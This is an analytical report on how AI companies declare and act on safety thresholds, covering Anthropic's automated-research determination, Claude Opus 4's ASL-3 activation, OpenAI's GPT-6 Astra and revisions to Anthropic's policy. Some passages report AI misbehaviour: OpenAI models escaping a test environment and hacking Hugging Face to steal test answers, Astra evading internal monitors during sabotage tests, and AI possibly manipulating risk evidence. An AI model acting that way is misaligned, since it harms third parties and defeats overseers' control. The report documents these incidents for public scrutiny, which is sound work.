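### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus and found that they described the threshold differently. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards. In the same version, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

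On November 10, eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. METR had published its two reports in the meantime, but the timing alone doesn't show that they changed Anthropic's mind.

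Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the new model's capabilities and risks, is dated one day before that filing. In it, the company said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

The two statements can both be true, because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's overall pace and where Anthropic expects it to lead. But a customer who read only the system card would reasonably have thought the threshold was still some way off. Zinner, writing on November 12, found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic therefore seems to have gone at least two days after telling investors about the most important determination under its safety policy without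 announcing it separately to anyone else.

Companies have good reason to rely on expectations, because a company that waited for proof would add its protections too late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time a new model's scores show that progress has doubled, researchers have already done the work that produced the model and may be well into building the next one.

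It also makes the determination much harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but it lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it couldn't discuss because of the redactions. Outsiders can argue about the index METR published, but they have almost no way to test a forecast they haven't seen.

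### What follows from the determination

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish more. Its policy contains more definite plans for this point, including the security projects, logs of AI development and tests of model behavior described earlier. The logs address a problem Anthropic raises in the filing, which is that as Claude takes over more of its research, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where no person or group can easily understand or control them.

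Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of the planned measures on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bug bounty pays outsiders to break Anthropic's safeguards. The company built an automated system and compared its results with those of bug bounties that had run from April to September. The goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

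None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop training models or withhold them. The policy also contains much stricter recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold. Under these, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither the most capable states nor a malicious insider with full access could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. The controls would have to cover even the company's chief executive. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

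It does promise to delay development in two situations, and both depend on what its competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
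- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its general pace and its expectations, just after saying that its newest released model did not meet it. So it is unclear whether Anthropic has a highly capable model yet, though the first promise also covers one that it will "imminently develop". McCandlish is responsible for interpreting the text. Even if he decides that the promises apply, the first would probably not require a delay, because OpenAI's best model was close to Anthropic's that autumn.

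Anthropic did slow down in one respect. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's plan for the automated-research threshold did not call for this pause.

The July version of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2, so it had not rewritten the threshold in the three weeks after declaring it met. Under that version, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. That report should give the status of the planned measures and go to an outside reviewer. If Anthropic determined that a model in internal use posed significantly greater risks than those it had already publicly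 analyzed, it would have to publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

### The case for letting the company decide

Anthropic's staff know things that an evaluator can't easily learn, because they use the unreleased models every day and see how training runs are going. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public releases might see steady progress apart from a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared. The acceleration is clearer once the internal models are included, and METR knew about those only because Anthropic shared the data.

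The company can also decide faster than an outside body. METR published its view of the July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later. At double the usual pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. An outside body that had to approve every determination might always be judging the previous generation of models.

If Anthropic has found ways to speed up research, publishing the details could help less careful developers do the same. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the methods, but not the verdict of someone who has seen them. METR freely published its overall conclusions about risk, despite the redactions.

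Outsiders also make mistakes. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was skeptical of these risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have kept to itself.

### The case for an outside judge

Amodei and McCandlish helped found Anthropic, whose progress they are judging, and the company was trying to sell shares when they made the November determination. Even scrupulous people in that position may settle close calls in their own favor without noticing. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company is at least free of that pressure.

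In its reviews, METR also found problems that Anthropic's internal process had missed or let through. In May, it found the miscounted survey answer and the weak argument built on the survey. In November, it revealed that "less than a factor of 2" had meant a figure close to 2. Neither review proved Anthropic's conclusion wrong, but both gave the public a less reassuring picture than Anthropic had.

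The problem may get worse as AI does more of the assessment work. Anthropic warns in its policy that, at this threshold, AI systems might carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. An outside evaluator could check this, though METR also used AI for data analysis, with free access from Anthropic.

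Anthropic accepts much of the argument for outsiders. It writes in its policy that third parties would probably be the best judges of which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws requiring audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Someone would have to measure that speed, and a company measuring its own would have a reason to report a low figure.

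The arguments from access and speed support letting a company declare early, on its own authority, that it has reached a threshold, but they are much weaker reasons for letting it decide alone that it has not. The company could fairly easily share both decisions with an evaluator that has full access. It could still declare a threshold at any time, but the evaluator could also declare one and trigger the same safeguards. Under that rule, METR would have had to say in the autumn whether "plausible" was enough, and most of the researchers involved might well have answered no.

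### What would settle the matter

Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the redacted evidence to people outside the company, and if Congress kept it confidential, competitors wouldn't see it. But it might not produce an answer, since METR's evaluators had already seen that evidence and remained uncertain.

Waiting would help somewhat. Each new model adds a point to the trend, and a few more could show whether the faster pace since October 2025 will last. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the measurements may be getting worse.

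Anthropic and an evaluator could agree in advance on the index, the baseline and the range of results that would count as a doubling. That would leave much less room to argue over whether a result of 1.97 counts. It would not make the index a better measure of research ability, so they would also need to agree on when to replace it.

METR could test Anthropic's forecasts without publishing them. Anthropic could give METR its predictions for the next models, with dates, and METR could later compare them with the results. METR would then need to tell the public only whether progress had been as fast as Anthropic expected when it declared the threshold met.

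## What companies did when a model reached a safety threshold

Companies usually decide whether a threshold has been met for a single model they are about to release, although Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of its overall pace. When a model came close to a threshold, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind generally applied the safeguards they had promised. They rarely concluded that the model had definitely crossed the threshold, and they usually had the safeguards ready by launch day. Most of these cases therefore don't show what a company would do if keeping its promise would hurt its business. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes closest to showing this.

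| Model | Threshold | Company's finding | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | Could not rule it out | Released with ASL-3 protections |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Released with High safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | Google DeepMind's first CBRN level | Could not rule it out at first, then found it not reached | No delay reported |
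| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google DeepMind's first cybersecurity level | Early warning triggered, level not reached | Released with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Released to paying users, with access for developers to follow |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out, then found it met | Partly delayed, with advanced cybersecurity work restricted |

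### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic decided to give its next flagship model ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model would need them. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to launch under ASL-2, but had improved on tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted the protections in place before they were required, and expected to improve them through use.

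The tests of Claude Opus 4 then gave mixed results. In the most realistic one, Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible, because the groups were small and a control score of 22% instead of 25% would have put the ratio over the limit.

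Anthropic's other tests disagreed with one another:

- On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83 and 0.72. Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as reassuring and a score above 0.8 as a sign that the model needed ASL-3.
- It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and slightly worse than older Claude models.
- It did better than expert virologists on a set of multiple-choice questions, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result no longer told Anthropic much.
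- It could not design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use.

Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon, but still made errors that would stop many attackers. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion from results like these. The tests could not have justified a confident answer either way, and Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3.

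Anthropic added filters that read users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. The weights are so large that, if the limit is low enough, a thief would probably be caught before finishing the download.

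At launch, the filters covered only biological weapons, not the chemical, radiological and nuclear ones that CBRN-3 also includes. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them.

The RSP also required Anthropic to rule out the need for the next tier, ASL-4, and Anthropic relied on weaker evidence for this. One expert spent two days with the model and found it about as capable as its predecessor. Anthropic also used a set of creative biology questions for which it had no clear passing score.

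### OpenAI's first High models

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines the High threshold. Like OpenAI's earlier models, the system was worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and it did no better than those models at troubleshooting virology experiments.

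ChatGPT agent was better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model at finding obscure information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried a version without safety training thought it would mostly help people who already had laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

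OpenAI justified the High label mainly by reasoning that several minor improvements could together carry a model across the threshold, since its earlier models had already been close. Without this reasoning, a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, could all be released without triggering the safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to classify the system as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI used almost the same words when it released the reasoning version of GPT-5.

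In cybersecurity, OpenAI warned in late 2025 that its models would probably reach the High level soon. In February 2026 it applied that label to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each with a passing score that OpenAI calls a "canary threshold": professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

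The two models were much closer on the web applications, where the new one scored 90% and the old one 87%. OpenAI uses this test to measure whether a model can attack consistently, and it had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model wasn't consistent enough. A gain of three percentage points therefore seems to have helped change the classification.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found that the model could not complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High label "a conservative deployment posture". OpenAI had written only that it could not rule out that the model had reached High. Sam Altman was less careful on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

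OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations for signs of attacks. Users who often did risky security work had to verify their identity to keep full access, and OpenAI could send some of their requests to a weaker model. OpenAI restricted the launch only mildly. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model immediately and that developers would later get API access, which would let them build it into their own software.

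### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL) and assesses a model more closely when it reaches that threshold. If the company still can't tell whether the model has reached the CCL, it records that it "cannot rule out" the CCL and adds safeguards as if the model had reached it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both set off the cybersecurity alert. The company concluded that neither had reached the CCL. Deep Think also set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached that CCL, but ruled it out after further analysis.

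Gemini 3 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert again. It solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer, harder one, and Google DeepMind decided it was below the CCL. It did not set off the weapons alert, even though it improved on Deep Think in some biology tests. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in between to focus more on likely real-world harm, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

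Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Several Google DeepMind models thus came close to a CCL, but the company did not confirm that any of them had reached one. It kept safeguards in place in both areas anyway, so the determinations mattered less in practice.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) formalized this approach by adding Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but still short of a Critical Capability Level (CCL). This makes it easier for the company to act early. It also means that a model can need extra safeguards for a long time without ever reaching a CCL.

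### Why "cannot rule out" became the usual finding

In a precautionary activation, a company applies a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

The main reason is that the available tests are much better at clearing a model than at proving it dangerous. OpenAI wrote that passing all three of its cybersecurity tests was necessary for the High capability level "but not sufficient", so however well GPT-5.3-Codex did, the tests could not have supported a stronger conclusion than "cannot rule out".

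Omitting a needed filter, which could contribute to mass deaths, is also a far worse mistake than adding an unnecessary one, which uses some computing power and annoys some biologists. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar argument in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wasn't certain that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous but would not risk it helping a terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, make a far more destructive weapon.

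The wording is also convenient for companies because it lets them release a model with safeguards without stating that the model can help someone make a bioweapon, and relax those safeguards later without contradicting themselves. Anthropic expressly kept the right to return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2.

Precaution is a good policy, but it's weak evidence that thresholds bind companies, because all of these companies already had safeguards ready. A company would find it much harder to say "we can't rule it out" about a finished model if the safeguards were still a year away.

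Anthropic handled doubt differently in February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against AI R&D-4, an earlier threshold for the ability to automate entry-level research at the company. It determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. For a model above the threshold, the policy required a written case explaining the risks from a model with goals of its own and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this work anyway by publishing a report on sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

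### Lapses and complaints

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which the text arguably required.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
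- In one area, it had not designed its tests to show a sixfold safety buffer. The buffer was a margin, measured in effective compute, between the point at which a test raised the alarm and the threshold itself.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most to the safety of its models. The three-day delay was trivial and gave staff time to improve the tests. The weak testing techniques were more serious because they make a model look less capable than it is, and an attacker would use stronger ones. The missing buffer reflected a flaw in the policy itself, which required a margin that Anthropic conceded nobody could yet predict with confidence.

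Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this list, which outsiders could hardly have compiled. But it dealt with most of the lapses by changing the rules. The new policy allowed six months between evaluations instead of three, clarified the passage about autonomy tests and no longer relied on a precise buffer. The exception was the weak testing techniques, which Anthropic mainly promised to improve. Some of the rule changes were reasonable, but a company that responds to breaches by amending its policy will tend to have a good compliance record even if its practices don't improve.

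In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made a more serious complaint about OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that doing so broke California law. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work when they use it heavily inside the company. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

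OpenAI said that a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. Irregular's results support OpenAI, because the model failed every long scenario. But OpenAI's own system card reports that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", which somewhat weakens its case. The dispute is hard to resolve without a definition of how much autonomy is enough, and OpenAI both wrote the ambiguous rule and interpreted it.

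The argument returned in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quotes three policy experts who thought the models appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

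A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of this definition covered the incident, but acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough for the first condition. An attack by two models on one company also can't show that either could break into "many" systems. The second condition fits the incident better, though the models had a specific goal and it is debatable how new their methods were.

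When Nolan asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, OpenAI did not answer directly. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnson also pointed out that the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which made it hard for OpenAI to repeat its February defense about long-range autonomy.

### Scoring companies on their promises

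The best-known systematic attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It graded 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

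This study measures how much outsiders can verify, which matters a great deal for promises that nobody enforces. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A firm with excellent security that it never describes would score zero, below a firm that describes mediocre security in detail. The study covers general promises about testing and security, but doesn't examine whether a company applied the right safeguards when a model reached a threshold.

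*Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, checked whether seven companies had run a controlled trial of how much their models help people with dangerous tasks. In July 2025, it found one trial by Anthropic and none by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Most of the companies were therefore judging how much their models help novices without testing this on novices. Google DeepMind later considered early results from an outside laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

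A proper study of thresholds would list every model that came near one, the safeguards the policy required at the time, and the date the company put each safeguard in place. The companies' system cards cover the models and required safeguards fairly well, but the dates only partly.

### Did a threshold delay Astra?

OpenAI's handling of Astra in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence that a threshold can slow a company down. On August 7, a day after concluding that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI said so publicly and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet new, stricter security controls. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, for dangerous or unauthorized actions. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model.

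OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports unusually firm evidence that Astra can develop cyberattacks. Experts gave it a target's source code and standard tools, but no advice. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's protections, though in a version that lacked some of them. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

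OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might be inflated, because the model had seen some of the test's old security flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from its training data.

A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular also reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware.

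The FrontierCyber set tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real products. Both conditions for Critical refer to hardened targets, so OpenAI could have cited this result to keep Astra at High. Instead, it relied on its own experts' findings and accepted the Critical label.

It is less clear that OpenAI carried out the "halt" in its framework. The company paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls. Under the framework, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the company announced its stricter controls together with its initial finding. On a literal reading, the halt might have ended almost immediately, though many readers of the framework probably expected a longer one.

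OpenAI's safeguards for Astra went beyond those it had used for earlier models. In tests with known tricks for getting help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use it with tools, and the company can automatically stop many of these tasks. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI's leadership still judged the safeguards sufficient.

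Some of the delay had another cause. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. The pauses were probably expensive, and they show that OpenAI was willing to stop some work for safety reasons. But OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident, which did not involve Astra, and a company without thresholds might also have paused training after its models hacked another firm.

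OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "the past several weeks" to strengthen the safeguards. Less than four weeks passed between its first warning and the launch. Neither announcement gives OpenAI's original planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the threshold delayed the launch. Astra was still in development in August, and some of those weeks might have been needed anyway.

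The limits on what customers can do with Astra are easier to measure. On a set of tasks that involve writing attacks to demonstrate a security flaw, it completed 2.4% without special access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders. OpenAI was clearly withholding a valuable ability from most customers. But the equivalent figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only a High rating, were 5% and 90%, so the Critical label doesn't explain most of this restriction.

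Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 is similarly hard to attribute to its safety policy, which did not require the pause. The company may have paused for the same reasons it wrote the policy, rather than because of the policy itself.

To prove that a threshold delayed a model, a company would need to show that the model was otherwise ready to sell, that a specific safeguard was missing, and that it released the model once that safeguard passed its tests. The most useful evidence would be a launch plan written before the company determined that the model had reached the threshold. The case would be stronger if a competitor released a similar model during the delay, because the company would then have had an obvious reason to stop waiting. Companies are unlikely to publish their launch plans, but they could show them to an outside evaluator, who could report how many days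 the safeguards delayed the release.

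## Whether incentives change where thresholds are set and when they are declared

A safety threshold that delays a launch costs the company money, so the company has a reason to find that its model falls below the threshold. With a ladder of capability levels used for marketing, the company has a reason to claim a new level, because the claim brings attention and no obligations. A contract trigger gives the two parties opposing interests. While a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI stood to keep the money Microsoft would lose.

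A company under this kind of pressure can slant its judgment of whether a particular model has reached a threshold, or it can rewrite the threshold before the model reaches it. Outsiders seldom see enough evidence to detect a slanted judgment, but they can compare the published versions of a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their policies while their models were approaching a threshold, and people disagree about whether the companies were applying what they had learned or backing away from their commitments.

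### What a finding is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large these pressures might be. Suppose OpenAI earns $40 billion a year and owes Microsoft 20% of it, or $8 billion. A verified declaration of AGI that ended the payments two years early would save OpenAI $16 billion. If the expert panel has a 50% chance of verifying it, declaring AGI is worth $8 billion to OpenAI on average. In the same example, a safety finding that delays a launch worth $1 billion a month by three months would cost $3 billion.

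| Finding | Calculation | Effect on the company that makes it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI reached, while payments depend on it | 20% × $40 billion × 2 years × 50% | Gains $8 billion, at Microsoft's expense |
| AGI reached, after payments stop depending on it | No payments change | Gains nothing |
| Safety threshold reached, safeguards three months late | 3 months × $1 billion | Loses $3 billion |
| Safety threshold reached, safeguards ready | No delay | Loses almost nothing |

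The panel halves the value of a declaration in this example, because OpenAI's board acting alone could have saved the full $16 billion. But even a 20% chance of verification would make attempting a declaration worth $3.2 billion, slightly more than the safety finding costs.

The smaller sum may still distort decisions more. With $8 billion at stake, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest a weak declaration of AGI. But when a company wrongly finds that a model is below a safety threshold, the risk falls on members of the public, who have no part in the decision and may never hear about it.

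How much a company loses by making an honest safety finding also depends heavily on how well it has prepared. If its safeguards are ready, it loses almost nothing, which may be why companies so readily said they "could not rule out" thresholds for which they already had protections. Starting work on safeguards early makes it easier for a company to be honest later.

The financial benefit of claiming a new capability level is hard to estimate. If claiming one raised OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 1%, its shareholders would gain about $8.5 billion, but there is little evidence that investors respond to levels this way.

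Money clearly isn't the only influence on when a company declares AGI. OpenAI never formally did so while the clause was in force, although it might have gained billions. A declaration would have risked a lawsuit against its most important partner, and OpenAI executives reportedly saw the clause as a way to get a better contract, which they could do just by threatening to declare AGI. OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era" five months after the payments stopped depending on a declaration.

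### The levels paper OpenAI didn't publish

The clearest reported case of a contract interfering with a scale of capability levels involves OpenAI's unpublished paper "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". In June 2025, while OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their agreement, WIRED described a September 2024 draft of the paper.

The draft defined the levels in more detail than the short phrases that The Decoder and others had printed. At Level 1, an AI uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. At Level 2, it can do harder tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert about an hour. The draft treated general capability as a spectrum and avoided a single definition of AGI.

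WIRED's sources said that the paper was close to publication and that people inside OpenAI cited the Microsoft partnership as a reason to hold it back. OpenAI denied withholding the paper to protect the partnership, and said the five levels were an early attempt at terminology, not a scientific paper. Another source told WIRED that the draft had not met OpenAI's technical standards.

A detailed scale might have been awkward for OpenAI. If it had published a paper that placed its models near the bottom, Microsoft could have quoted the paper against any declaration of AGI in the next year or two. The Decoder had already matched the charter's definition of AGI to Level 5, when OpenAI was telling staff that it was only approaching Level 2. Vague levels left the board freer to decide that AGI had arrived, which preserved the threat of a declaration.

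That shows a motive, but the evidence that OpenAI acted on it comes from anonymous sources, and the company disputes it. After April 2026, with the AGI clause gone, OpenAI could have published the paper without affecting the contract, but it does not seem to have done so. This is weak evidence for the explanation about quality, since OpenAI might also have seen no point by then in publishing a two-year-old draft about beginner-level chatbots.

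### A security exclusion eight days before ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) offers better evidence because the company logs every amendment. The most suspicious amendment, one of the shortest, came on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee whom a foreign government had recruited.

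The charitable reading is that building ASL-3 taught Anthropic what the standard could realistically achieve. The standard was mainly meant to stop criminals and other outside attackers. A skilled engineer who already has access to the systems is much harder to stop, and controls strict enough to do so might slow down everyone who works on the models. If Anthropic had realized that its controls would not stop such a person, saying so was better than claiming to meet the old standard.

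On a critical reading, Anthropic removed a requirement it was about to miss. Anthropic's log calls the change "a minor revision", which seems to understate it. The earlier text of the standard covered sophisticated employees acting alone, who are plausible thieves. At higher levels, Anthropic itself recommends that developers guard against malicious employees with full access.

Both readings could be true, since a company can learn that it can't meet a standard and then lower it. The timing counts against Anthropic because the change affected a duty that was about to take effect, whereas the same amendment a year earlier would have looked routine.

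### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3 of the RSP was a much larger change. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises unconditionally to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but protection against theft by capable states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, is now only an industry recommendation.

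Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests left models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might not be able to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later. It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

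These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the April text of the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the implied promise to pause because of what it expected to happen, before the promise had been tested.

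Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and setting easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, which were still undefined. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. This counts in Anthropic's favor, since the end of its promise to pause was widely noticed, while few outsiders would have noticed weak requirements for the new tiers.

The timing is again less favorable to Anthropic. It had just judged, with some doubt, that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating entry-level research. Two weeks later, Version 3 abolished the threshold, along with the duty to write a case explaining the risks from any model that crossed it. The next model might well have crossed AI R&D-4 if it had still been in place.

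Version 3 also left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have concluded that AI was unlikely to cause a radiological or nuclear catastrophe. That would be a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic could have included it briefly.

In their assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They compare three options for Anthropic: keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt the company to argue that its own models added little risk; or drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep.

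They still had several complaints:

- Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable.
- Other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.
- Anthropic could have made cheap unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level.
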